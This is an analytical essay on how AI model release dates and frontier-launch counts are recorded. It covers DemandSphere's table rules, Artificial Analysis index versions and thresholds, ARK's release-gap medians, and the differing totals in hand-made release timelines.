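In its public changelog, DemandSphere explains why it left DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 out of its table of frontier models. It also gives its reasons there for most of its decisions about staged releases. These decisions cover models that only some people can use, weights that a developer has promised but not published, and names that may not belong to any model.

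DemandSphere, which sells a service that tracks how often brands appear in AI answers, built the table because its staff kept looking up benchmarks, prices and release dates on dozens of developers' pages. The table opened on 9 April 2026 with 40 models. DemandSphere considered it a key feature that the table listed only a few dozen models, but by 22 November it listed 154.

### GPT-6 Astra's first week

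Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI had released its new flagship model. Schoon (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*, reported the same day that readers couldn't use it yet. Both reports were right because OpenAI released the model in stages. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, "a limited set of organizations" got the model that day, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it "over the coming days". Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported on 4 September that it was reaching Business and Pro subscribers.

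OpenAI's API changelog lists Astra as released on 3 September, which seems to conflict with the launch post. Probably only the selected organisations could call it at first. Someone who read only the changelog would record 3 September as the date every developer got API access.

DemandSphere dates Astra to 3 September and adds "GA September 8", for general availability. OpenAI's changelog has no such entry for Astra. The date most likely comes from AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), which announced on 8 September that Amazon's cloud customers could use the model. If so, DemandSphere recorded one distributor's date as if it applied everywhere. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so Astra followed it by two days or seven, depending on which date a researcher uses.

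Access to a model labelled "generally available" may still be restricted. On 8 September, OpenAI declared its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind "generally available through the trusted-access program", so only approved organisations could use it.

The table compares Astra with four other staged launches. The dates for those four come from DemandSphere.

| Launch | Possible dates in 2026 | DemandSphere's record |
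|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September (selected organisations), 4 September (first ChatGPT subscribers), 8 September (Amazon's cloud) | 3 September, with 8 September as general availability |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September (vetted cyber defenders), by 14 October (subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan) | 30 September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September (Fable for everyone, Mythos for approved users) | Two entries, both 1 September |
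| GLM-5.3 | By 23 August (hosted service), 28 August (weights) | Listed as closed, then changed to open on 29 August |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October (preview API), end of October (promised weights) | 6 October, closed |

### Restricted versions of a model

Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon through a programme for organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of members, and Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* adds selected cloud customers and security companies. AI Ultra subscribers got Argon about two weeks later, which DemandSphere logged as "an access change to an existing entry rather than a release". DemandSphere's table therefore lists Argon as a third-quarter release, although these subscribers got access in the fourth quarter.

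Anthropic instead used two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for what DemandSphere describes as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, but only approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos. DemandSphere had given Mythos models their own rows since June, and on 3 September it adopted a general rule that a "restricted-access sibling" gets its own entry. Under that rule it listed Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber next to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The three launches by Anthropic, Google and Meta on 1 and 2 September added five rows to the table, but would have added three without the restricted siblings.

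The new rule would have admitted a model that DemandSphere had already excluded. On 23 August it had left out GPT-5.6 Cyber because it regarded cybersecurity versions as specialised variants. After the rule changed, DemandSphere still left the model out until it could check the specifications. On 10 November it added the successor, GPT-6 Cyber, and considered the matter closed. The entry doesn't mention adding GPT-5.6 Cyber, so the table may still be missing one model for August.

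GPT-5.6 Cyber arguably deserved a row more than Mythos 5.1 did. OpenAI calls it a "purpose-trained" model in its changelog entry for 7 August, whereas Mythos 5.1 differs from Fable 5.1 only in its safeguards.

The rule also depends on what companies call their products. According to DemandSphere, Google gives trusted defenders Argon without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI planned to offer Astra with looser safeguards through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders. All three companies were offering or planning two levels of safeguards for one model, but only Anthropic gave the second level a separate name and got two rows. DemandSphere considered a separate row for Astra under Daybreak but decided against it because OpenAI's website was blocking its requests and DemandSphere doesn't add models based only on secondary reports.

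A buyer may well want separate rows for the two versions of a model, since they have different customers and conditions. In a history of capabilities, separate rows would count one model twice. A dataset can serve both purposes with one row per model and a linked table of access levels, each with its own date. Someone studying cyber misuse would mostly need the second table, because the version with looser safeguards is the relevant one for that work.

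### Promised and delivered weights

Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 as a hosted service. On 28 August, after a safety review, it uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. DemandSphere kept a single row for the model and changed its access field from closed to open. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out with its weights on 26 August. Sorting the two models by weights date therefore puts GLM-5.3 second, even though it was available as a hosted service first.

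DemandSphere's changelog for October and November 2026 includes six promises to publish a model's weights after launch.

| Model | Developer | Weights promised for | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November | 2 November |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | Within a week of 5 November | 15 November |
| Hy4 | Tencent | No date in the changelog | 20 November |
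| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 23 October | Not logged |
| Beam | Reflection AI | Later in October | Not logged |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | End of October | Not logged |

The last three developers may have released their weights on time. All three sets were due in late October, and the changelog has no entries between 20 October and 10 November, so it could have missed them. DemandSphere also described Inkling 2 Small as opening "on time", although the weights took ten days instead of seven.

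Beam and Mistral Large 4 were both closed when DemandSphere added them. Developers could already call Mistral Large 4 through a preview API, but Reflection AI had only opened a waiting list for Beam. Beam's date of 5 October is therefore an announcement date, like the December date for o3.

A promised date for the weights needs its own field, and the actual release date should stay blank until the files appear. Recording when the model's status was last checked also helps. DemandSphere confirmed on 17 November that Hy4 was still closed, and it still listed the model as closed on 20 November, when Tencent published the weights. The listing was wrong for two days before DemandSphere corrected it, but it would have stayed accurate if it had said "closed when checked on 17 November".

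### Models that may not exist

Two price directories list a model called GPT-5.6 Terra Pro, with a release date of 9 July 2026 and a price of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. DemandSphere looked up the model in OpenAI's documentation and got an error, while the page for GPT-5.6 Terra loaded normally. Both the August and current versions of OpenAI's API changelog list only Sol, Terra and Luna for 9 July.

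The directories' details are also suspicious because they combine a launch date with prices that didn't exist at launch. According to the changelog, OpenAI cut Terra's price by 20% on 30 July, and $2 and $12 are the prices after the cut. Someone may have mistaken GPT-5.6's Pro mode setting for a separate model, though that's only a guess.

Anonymous models cause the opposite problem, because they exist but nobody outside the developer knows who made them. In August a model became available under only the name ox-alpha. DemandSphere tested its tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, and all 30 results matched GLM-5.3. On 23 August DemandSphere concluded that ox-alpha was probably GLM-5.3 and didn't need a new row in the table. A few days later Z.ai revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not in the table. The test had identified the right model family but couldn't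 distinguish between the two models.

DemandSphere now lists an anonymous model only once its developer is confirmed, so the recorded date can fall well after people started using it. MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed more than 200 trillion tokens under the name Space Bunny before its identity became known, and DemandSphere dates it to 19 October. Unlike a list of launches, a list of the models people were using would need the earlier date.

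In November the same rule excluded a model called Gestalt, which was rated 1,931 on a design benchmark, compared with 1,713 for Claude Fable 5.2. The dataset therefore had no row or release date for one of the best models on that benchmark.

Waiting for confirmation can also leave out an ordinary release. Moonshot released Kimi K2.8 Preview on 11 September, but by 23 September DemandSphere had not been able to confirm it from any Moonshot source, and found it odd that version 2.8 had come after K3. It added the model on 30 September, so anyone who had counted September's releases from the table a day earlier would have missed it. But the same caution kept "Kimi K3.1 Pro Prime" out of the table. A directory listed that model as a release of 20 November, but it appears nowhere in Moonshot's own channels.

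A separate list of candidates, with a reason and a status for each, would let researchers count releases with and without the doubtful ones. It would also help the maintainer keep track of past decisions. DemandSphere wrote on 20 November that it had never noticed Atria Dawn, a model released on 11 September, but it had considered a preview of the model with the same date and excluded it on 30 September.

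### Mistakes in models that do exist

On 10 April 2026, the day after the table opened with 40 models, DemandSphere corrected six release dates. Two days later it reported that it had checked the dates of all 42 models then in the table against official sources. The changelog doesn't name the six models, so anyone who had already used the data would have to compare the old and new versions to find them.

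In a later check on 30 September, limited to OpenAI's models, DemandSphere compared all 18 OpenAI rows with OpenAI's documentation and found mistakes in nine. It made 17 corrections: four prices, six context windows (how much text a model can take in at once) and seven knowledge cutoffs (when a model's training data ends). None of the corrections changed a release date, so the high error rate is weak evidence of how reliable the release dates are.

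DemandSphere blamed third-party directories for the wrong prices, but judging by OpenAI's changelog, some of those prices were probably right at launch and then went out of date. DemandSphere had listed GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 for input and $6 for output. The correct prices were $0.20 and $1.20, which matches the 80% cut that OpenAI made on 30 July. The old price of GPT-5.6 Terra, which DemandSphere had corrected earlier the same day, differed from the new one by exactly the 20% cut. If each price had been recorded with the date it took effect, these entries would have remained accurate.

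DemandSphere's table grew from 100 models on 29 August to 154 on 22 November, and the additions named in its changelog account for every increase except one. Between 20 October and 10 November, the total rose from 127 to 141, but the changelog names only four new models for that period, so ten models seem to have been added without a published reason.

Additions and removals matter most to anyone using the table to measure how often models are released. In April DemandSphere removed GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as legacy models. In November it added three models that had come out between November 2025 and April 2026. DemandSphere's *State of Frontier AI* (2026) charts releases over time from the same data and warns that it undercounts earlier periods. Some of any rise in those charts therefore comes from which older models DemandSphere chose to keep.

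### Which source to check first

These cases suggest an order for checking a release:

1. **The developer's post.** This is the best source for the announcement date and for who gets access first. It may describe plans that later change, so "over the coming days" is not a date.
2. **The API documentation or changelog.** This is where to check that a model name exists and when developers could call it. It was enough to rule out GPT-5.6 Terra Pro.
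3. **The weights repository.** The files themselves settle the weights date. Some news coverage on 28 August reported that GLM-5.3's weights hadn't appeared, but they were in Z.ai's repository. A repository can also be the only announcement, as it was for Shanghai AI Laboratory's Sage S2.1 Flash.
4. **An archived copy of the page.** Developers edit their pages. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted the launch post on 3 September as promising access through "the OpenAI API and AWS", and a later version of the post adds Microsoft Azure. OpenAI also changed its changelog entry for 7 August, where daybreak-red-latest became gpt-daybreak-red-latest.
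5. **Press reports.** Journalists often record rollout dates that the developer never adds to its post. They can get the stage wrong, though. Some reported in November that Microsoft's MAI-Code-2-Flash was generally available when Microsoft had it in private preview.
6. **Directories.** They are useful for finding out that something may have come out, but not for confirming it. Two of them dated a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash to 5 November, 97 days after its release.

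The order of sources is a default, because each source is good for a different kind of date. A repository is better than a launch post for the date the weights were released, and a news report can be better than either for the date subscribers got access. Cloud providers' announcements are first-hand evidence only for their own services, so Amazon's date for Astra should not have been used as the general release date. If two good sources disagree, the dataset should include both dates and a note on what each refers to.

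### A record for GPT-6 Astra

Two of Astra's launch channels need more than one date. On 3 September, Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that Microsoft was giving the model to customers in a limited-access programme on Foundry, its AI platform. Microsoft edited the post the next day, and the post's web address now includes "now generally available", so wider access on Foundry probably began on 4 September.

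The technology site Notebookcheck reports that the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, announced on 4 September that Astra's rollout had reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers. But they could use it only in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's agent for longer tasks, and needed a Pro plan to use it in an ordinary chat. An "app date" field is too vague here unless it also names the plan and the product.

In the sample record below, "high" confidence means the organisation providing the access or document gave the date. "Medium" means the date, or who had access on that date, depends on a second-hand report or an inference. A working dataset would also need a column for the date someone last checked each row.

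| Field | Date in 2026 | Who had access | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 3 September | Not applicable | OpenAI's launch post | High |
| First outside access | 3 September | Organisations chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI's launch post | High |
| OpenAI API | 3 September | Probably only chosen organisations at first | OpenAI's API changelog | Medium |
| ChatGPT Pro and Business | 4 September | Subscribers, as the rollout reached them | Hall | Medium |
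| ChatGPT Plus | 4 September | Subscribers, in Work and Codex only | Notebookcheck | Medium |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Unknown | Workspaces whose administrator turns it on | OpenAI's launch post | — |
| Microsoft Foundry, limited | 3 September | Customers in the limited-access programme | Sweetman and Moneypenny | High |
| Microsoft Foundry, general | 4 September | Foundry customers | Sweetman and Moneypenny | Medium |
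| Amazon Bedrock, general | 8 September | Amazon's cloud customers | AWS | High |
| General availability from OpenAI | None listed | — | OpenAI's API changelog | — |
| Weights | None announced | — | OpenAI's launch post | — |
| Technical report | 3 September | Everyone, as a system card | OpenAI's launch post | Medium |

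## Artificial Analysis: a score threshold and "four frontier launches in eight days"

A dataset with a date for every stage of a release still needs a rule for which models count as frontier. The testing company Artificial Analysis has used a fixed threshold, a score above 50 on its Intelligence Index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers xAI's Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released between 8 and 16 July. After these launches, six companies had a model above 50, up from two in early June.

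The index is a weighted average of a model's results on nine tests, including tests of office work, programming and scientific problems. A score threshold has an advantage over a record rule because it also counts models that come close to the best one. But anyone who uses a threshold has to know which version of the index produced the score and which setting the model ran at.

### Dates, effort settings and access

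On its AI Trends page, Artificial Analysis plots models' capability against their release dates, with a line for the highest score to date. It doesn't explain there how it sets the dates, and its methodology page, which covers prompts, weights and time limits in great detail, doesn't seem to include a dating rule either. So a reader can't tell whether a staged launch like GPT-6 Astra's should be dated from its announcement or from when ordinary customers got access.

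Artificial Analysis scores each effort setting separately. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the changelog on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* had separate entries for the model without reasoning, at low effort, and so on. In a copy of the leaderboard from 31 May, on lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), GPT-5.5 holds three of the top six places, each at a different setting. The chart of scores against release date avoids this repetition by showing only each model's highest-scoring setting.

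That is sensible for a chart, but it lets a model pass the threshold at a setting few customers use. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, but a chart that Willison reproduced in August shows it at about 50 or below on low effort. The differences between settings have since grown. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task.

Artificial Analysis scores previews, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, like any other model. Some of its charts also include models with no public API, which are labelled. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of the index on 16 June, it ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points, although the model was unavailable at the time. It named Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, as the best model that people could use. The July article says that Fable 5 had held first place since 9 June. Fable 5 did have the highest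 score throughout that period, but it was not available for all of it.

Counting models whose weights are only promised can make an even larger difference. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) called Kimi K3.1 Pro the best open-weight model, with 46 points, while noting that Moonshot had not yet released the weights. That put open-weight models 12 points behind the leader. The best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind. Moonshot published the weights six days later, so the 12-point gap was only slightly premature, but until then a list that dates open models by the release of their weights would have had to use the 26-point gap.

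### Four launches, five or none

The eight days run from the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July to that of Kimi K3 on 16 July, or nine calendar dates counting both ends. The article counts GPT-5.6 as one launch, although all three of its sizes scored above 50, so the four launches added six models to the chart.

Epoch AI's data from September has the same four launches and a fifth, by Thinking Machines Lab. The table gives the highest-scoring size of GPT-5.6 and the larger of the two Inkling models.

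| Model | Release date | Intelligence Index, July | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 54 | 153.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 59 | 161.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 51 | 154.33 |
| Inkling | 15 July | Not in the article | 148.73 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 57 | 157.33 |

None of the five set an ECI record, because Claude Fable 5 had scored higher in June, at 162.48. Artificial Analysis pointed out that none took first place on its Intelligence Index either. Fable 5 stayed first, although its lead fell from four points to one.

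Inkling is the easiest of the five to leave out because it scored almost 14 points below the record on Epoch AI's scale and slightly below GPT-5, which was then 11 months old. Someone studying how often companies launch models would still want to include it, since the developer's staff, customers and competitors all had a new model to deal with that week.

The number of frontier launches in those days depends on the rule:

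| Rule | Launches, 8–16 July |
|---|---|
| Any launch in Epoch AI's data | 5 |
| Intelligence Index above 50 | 4 |
| Intelligence Index above 52 | 3 |
| Intelligence Index above 55 | 2 |
| New ECI record | 0 |

Artificial Analysis gives no reason for choosing 50. Two of the six companies, Meta and Z.ai, had a best score of 51, so raising the threshold by a point would have left four companies.

The article's main claim is that more companies had come close to the leaders. A record rule counts only the company in front, so the zero in the last row isn't a good reason to dismiss that claim. A better test is to lower the ECI threshold to 153.90, just low enough to include all four launches, and count the companies with a model at or above it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had one on 1 June, and six companies did on 16 July. The group had therefore grown on Epoch AI's scale too, though by three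 companies instead of four.

On Epoch AI's scale, the group of six includes Google instead of Z.ai. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released in February, has an ECI of 154.61, higher than Grok 4.5 or Muse Spark 1.1. On version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46, eight points below Grok 4.5. So the claim that the frontier had widened is fairly well supported, but a claim about which companies were on it would need more than one index.

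It's less clear that the cluster was unusual. Between 16 and 24 April, also eight days, Epoch AI's data lists launches from six companies: Claude Opus 4.7, a beta of Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Max, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four of these models, or five if the Grok 4.3 beta counts, scored above 50 on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use at the time. By the July article's rule, April had a cluster at least as large, but it no longer qualified after Artificial Analysis changed the index in June.

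### What a score of 50 meant in June, July and October

Artificial Analysis published version 4.1 on 16 June, so the scores on its site in early June came from version 4.0. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a leaderboard that republishes the scores, listed eight companies above 50 on 7 June: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi, xAI and DeepSeek. Moonshot is a ninth, because the 31 May copy of the leaderboard gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 54. The count of "two in early June" is correct only for scores that Artificial Analysis later recalculated under version 4.1.

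The change affected some companies much more than others:

| Model | Version 4.0, 7 June | Version 4.1, 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 53.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

Version 4.1 gave more weight to agentic tasks, replaced two tests with harder ones and dropped a test on which the best models had become hard to tell apart. The two leaders lost about five points each, and Google, MiniMax and Xiaomi lost 11 or 12, although no model had changed in those nine days. A researcher who saved the scores on 7 June and again on 17 July would have seen the number of companies above 50 fall from at least nine to six, whereas the article reported a rise from two to six.

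Recalculating the earlier scores was right because it lets readers compare June and July on the same tests. But it means the starting figure of two can't be found in any leaderboard from the time. Artificial Analysis no longer shows its old leaderboards, so the blogger datamager had to recover them from the Internet Archive.

Version 5 came out on 27 October with another set of harder tests. The table compares each company's best score in July with its best in October.

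| Company | Version 4.1, 17 July | Version 5, 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 57 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 51 | GLM-5.3, 32 |
| Google | 50 or below | Gemini 4 Argon, 50 |
| Companies above 50 | 6 | 2 |

The tests had changed and the companies had all released newer models, so it would be wrong to conclude from these scores that Z.ai's models had become much worse or that four companies had fallen off the frontier. On Epoch AI's scale, the record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November.

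A threshold relative to the top score would have the same problem. The July article also describes the newcomers as within single digits of first place, and the lowest was nine points behind. At least eight companies were within nine points of first place on the early June scores, six on the July scores and three on the October scores. Harder tests can widen the gaps between models as well as lower all their scores.

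The announcements of versions 4.1 and 5 have no model in common, so they don't show how the same model scores under both. The oldest model named in the version 5 announcement is GLM-5.3, from August. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model architectures, found matching Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of its 110 entries. On 2 November, only 15 of those 87 had a version 5 total. Raschka marked the missing totals as unavailable and kept the version 4.3.2 scores in a separate field. Globaia, whose website charts AI progress since 2023, switched to Epoch AI's index in November because version 5 had "re-scored only the newest models".

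According to the version history on its methodology page, Artificial Analysis used nine numbered versions of the index in 2026, four of them introduced in September. Even a small revision can move a model from 48 to above 50. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that one in August changed most models' scores by less than a point but raised Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7 points. Anyone collecting these scores should save each one with its version number and date.

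### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis has to replace tests that have become too easy, but its score is a weighted average, so it falls whenever a harder test replaces an easier one. The top score was 69 in August 2025, according to datamager, and 63 a year later.

With version 5, the company launched a second measure for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis describes the Progress Index as "one scale that stays consistent over time", which it estimates with item response theory. Examiners use this method to compare students who sat different versions of an exam. In a common form, a model with ability $\theta$ has the following chance of passing an item:

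$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $b$ is an item's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the results.

Suppose an invented model has an ability of 2 and takes two tests with difficulties of 0 and 1, where $a$ is 1 for every test. It should score about 88% and 73%, an average of 81%. If a test of difficulty 4 replaces the easier test, the model should score about 12% on it, and its average falls to 43%. Its estimated ability is still 2 because the method accounts for the new test's difficulty.

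This only works if enough models have been run on both old and new tests. A 2023 model that was never run on any of the version 5 tests can be placed on the scale only through a chain of later models whose results overlap. If few models link two sets of tests, an error in their results shifts all the scores on one side of the link.

Datamager had built a scale of this kind from Artificial Analysis' published results before Artificial Analysis launched its own. Datamager keeps each model's score fixed once published and fits new tests around the old models. OpenAI's o1 is set at 1,200 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,900, the highest of any model at the time. GPT-5.6 therefore appears to have set a record on this scale, so a rule that counts only record-setting models would count one launch in the July cluster instead of none.

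The charts over time on the AI Trends page now use the Progress Index, while the comparison of companies' current best models still uses the Intelligence Index. A threshold on the Progress Index would keep its meaning from one year to the next, but, as with a fixed compute threshold, more and cheaper models would pass it every year. By August, the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash had reached 50 on the Intelligence Index at about 3 cents per task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 in July. A fixed threshold on a stable scale works well for measuring when a level of capability became common, but a threshold for counting frontier releases has to rise with the best models.

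### ARK's median gaps

ARK Investment Management, a US fund company, used Artificial Analysis' data to calculate the median gap between frontier releases. It found a gap of 37.5 days in 2023, 13.5 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 11 in early 2026. These figures circulate without the inclusion rule or the list of releases used to calculate them, so nobody outside ARK can reproduce them.

As a rough check of how much the missing rule matters, the table compares ARK's medians with two recounts based on Epoch AI's release dates. The first uses every day when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a model that has an ECI score. The second uses every day when any company released a model that beat the record or came within three points of it. Both run from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of June 2026 and leave out gaps that cross from one year into the next.

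| Period | ARK's median gap | Four companies, all releases | All companies, near the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37.5 days | 28 days | No gaps |
| 2024 | 13.5 days | 20 days | 34.5 days |
| 2025 | 17 days | 7.5 days | 23 days |
| Early 2026 | 11 days | 12 days | 14 days |

All three series have shorter gaps in 2026 than when they began, so the long-run fall is probably real. But the year-to-year changes differ between the series. ARK's median rose between 2024 and 2025, while both recounts fell. Between 2025 and early 2026, ARK's median fell and the four-company recount rose. Much of that rise comes from how Google named and dated its models in 2025, when seven versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash accounted for seven of the year's 31 release days.

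The cell for 2023 is empty because no other company's model came within five points of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's scale that year. ARK's list, with its median gap of 37.5 days, must therefore have included models well behind the best one, perhaps each company's flagship. That is a legitimate rule, but a reader who took "frontier" to mean close to the best would misunderstand the figure.

Others have also reached different results. Segreto found that the mean gap between flagship releases from seven companies was 38 days in 2023, almost the same as ARK's median, but fell to 29 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Tunguz, an investor, used Artificial Analysis's data and found no trend in the monthly number of releases by major companies since November 2025.

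ARK's figures for individual companies rest on very small samples. With two releases a year for xAI, the "median" gap is just the one gap between them. If the two releases in 2025 were Grok 3 and Grok 4, that gap was 142 days by xAI's launch dates, but 91 days using Epoch AI's date for Grok 3, which is when developers could call it through the API. Adding Grok 4 Fast in September would give two gaps, of 142 and 72 days by launch date, with a median of 107. Any of these could be the company's figure for the year, so a change from one year to the next would be very weak evidence about xAI's pace.

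In an incomplete year, the time since the latest release is not counted as a gap until the next model comes out. Splitting the data by calendar year can also exclude a long gap permanently. In Epoch AI's data, the four companies released nothing between 17 December 2025 and 5 February 2026. This 50-day gap is longer than any within 2024, 2025 or the first half of 2026, but neither the 2025 median nor the 2026 median includes it. Counting it in 2026 would leave the four-company median at 12 days and raise the mean from about 10 days to 13.

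## Hand-made timelines: the same years, very different counts

Many of the release counts people quote come from timelines kept by one person or a small company. Their totals for 2025 range from 24 to about 237, mostly because the lists reasonably differ in what they cover. Several lists also contain mistakes, and one missing row led two authors to the wrong conclusion about Meta.

### Five totals for 2025

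Segreto's list is the shortest of those that give annual totals. It covers flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It starts on 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out, and uses release dates that Segreto checked against the developers' announcements. It excludes image and video models, as well as embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search.

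Mehmet Baykar's Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker covers ten companies and leaves out fine-tunes, research checkpoints, community uploads and models for images, audio or video. It still has 223 rows going back to 2018, 63 of them for OpenAI, so it must include many models that were never flagships. The figures here come from Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a machine-generated report on a copy of the tracker from 1 September 2026.

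Alan Thompson's *Models Table*, on the website LifeArchitect, covers models from any organisation and lists more than 800. It gives only the month of each announcement, so it is too coarse to measure gaps in days. It also includes models that a developer demonstrated or described but never released, and marks them by colour. OpenAI's o3-preview and o3 have separate entries, in 2024 and 2025, which is right given what ARC Prize found about the two models.

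*When every LLM was released* is a timeline of the models available through LLM Gateway, which sells access to many companies' models through one API. It lists the developer's release date for each model and the date the gateway added it. Dataku's *AI model release frequency by quarter*, a post on an anonymous blog, counts "notable" models, meaning those with a technical report or from an established lab. The post gives totals but no list of models, so its figures deserve the least trust.

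| List | Companies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 3 times |
| Baykar | 10 | 21 | 55 | 84 | 4 times |
| LLM Gateway | 55 | 8 | 49 | 186 | 23 times |
| *Models Table* (approximate) | Any | 149 | 254 | 237 | 1.6 times |
| Dataku | Any | 162 | 277 | 132 by June | 1.6 times, at the same pace |

Segreto's list misses the first ten weeks of 2023, so the threefold rise it shows is slightly too high. At the same pace over the full year, 2023 would have had about ten releases, and the rise would be 2.4-fold.

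### More companies or more models from each

SwiftAlerts published no annual totals, but it counted 44 releases by five companies from the start of 2023 to June 2026. Over roughly the same period, Segreto counted 67 by seven companies and Baykar 215 by ten. That works out at about 9 releases per company for SwiftAlerts, 10 for Segreto and 22 for Baykar. SwiftAlerts and Segreto therefore differ mainly because Segreto also covers xAI and Moonshot. Baykar's total is 3.2 times Segreto's, and the number of companies explains less than half of that:

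$$\frac{215}{67} \approx \underbrace{\frac{10}{7}}_{\text{companies}} \times \underbrace{2.25}_{\text{releases per company}} \approx 3.2.$$

The rest must come largely from point releases and smaller sizes. Anthropic and DeepSeek allow a clean comparison because neither had released a model before 2023. SwiftAlerts lists 13 releases for Anthropic and 5 for DeepSeek, while Baykar lists 27 and 21. Baykar's list runs six weeks longer, which can account for only a few of the extra rows. DeepSeek's count differs more between the lists because the company often updates a model without changing its major version number.

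The *Models Table* is long for a different reason. Nearly all of the difference in length from Segreto's list comes from organisations outside Segreto's seven companies, including universities and hobbyists. By early June the table listed 132 models for 2026, only 24 of them from those seven companies. Segreto counted 23 for 2026 up to mid-July. Some of the other organisations' models have little to do with chatbots, such as one trained on sleep recordings. At least 36 of the 132 have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the smallest has 26 million.

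LLM Gateway's total also depends on what counts as a model. Four of the 12 newest entries on its timeline in October 2026 were for models that generate images or video. Its *AI models released in 2024* has three entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Anthropic released only two versions that year. It also lists "Auto Route" and "Custom Model", which are functions of the gateway, as releases from January 2024.

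### The first quarter of 2026

Two more lists have figures for this quarter. The marketing agency Digital Applied published its *Frontier Model Release Velocity Index 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) for clients who need to know how often to re-evaluate their models. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* is an automated dashboard with monthly totals. Neither Segreto nor Baykar has a published total for the quarter, so for each of them the table uses a proportional share of the total for a longer period.

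| List | January to March 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Segreto | About 11 | Share of 23 releases up to 16 July |
| Digital Applied | 12 | Rows in its table; the headline figure is "12+" |
| Baykar | About 23 | Share of 55 releases up to 31 July |
| LM Market Cap | 51 | Monthly totals of 10, 20 and 21 |
| *Models Table* | About 60 | Entries before April |

Similar totals are poor evidence that two compilers have measured the same thing. Segreto and Digital Applied report similar totals, but their lists can have at most one release in common. Digital Applied's 12 models come from Alibaba, Xiaomi, MiniMax, StepFun, NVIDIA and Anthropic, and of these developers only Anthropic is on Segreto's list.

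Digital Applied includes a model if it passes any of four tests: leading a major benchmark, setting a new price floor, adding a modality or a larger context window, or changing the safeguards in a way that allows new uses. The tests are clear enough to check, and GPT-5.4 should have passed. The report ranks it first for intelligence and says its launch on 5 March prompted rivals to respond. Yet the table omits GPT-5.4, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI gave all three higher scores than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model from a leading American lab in the table.

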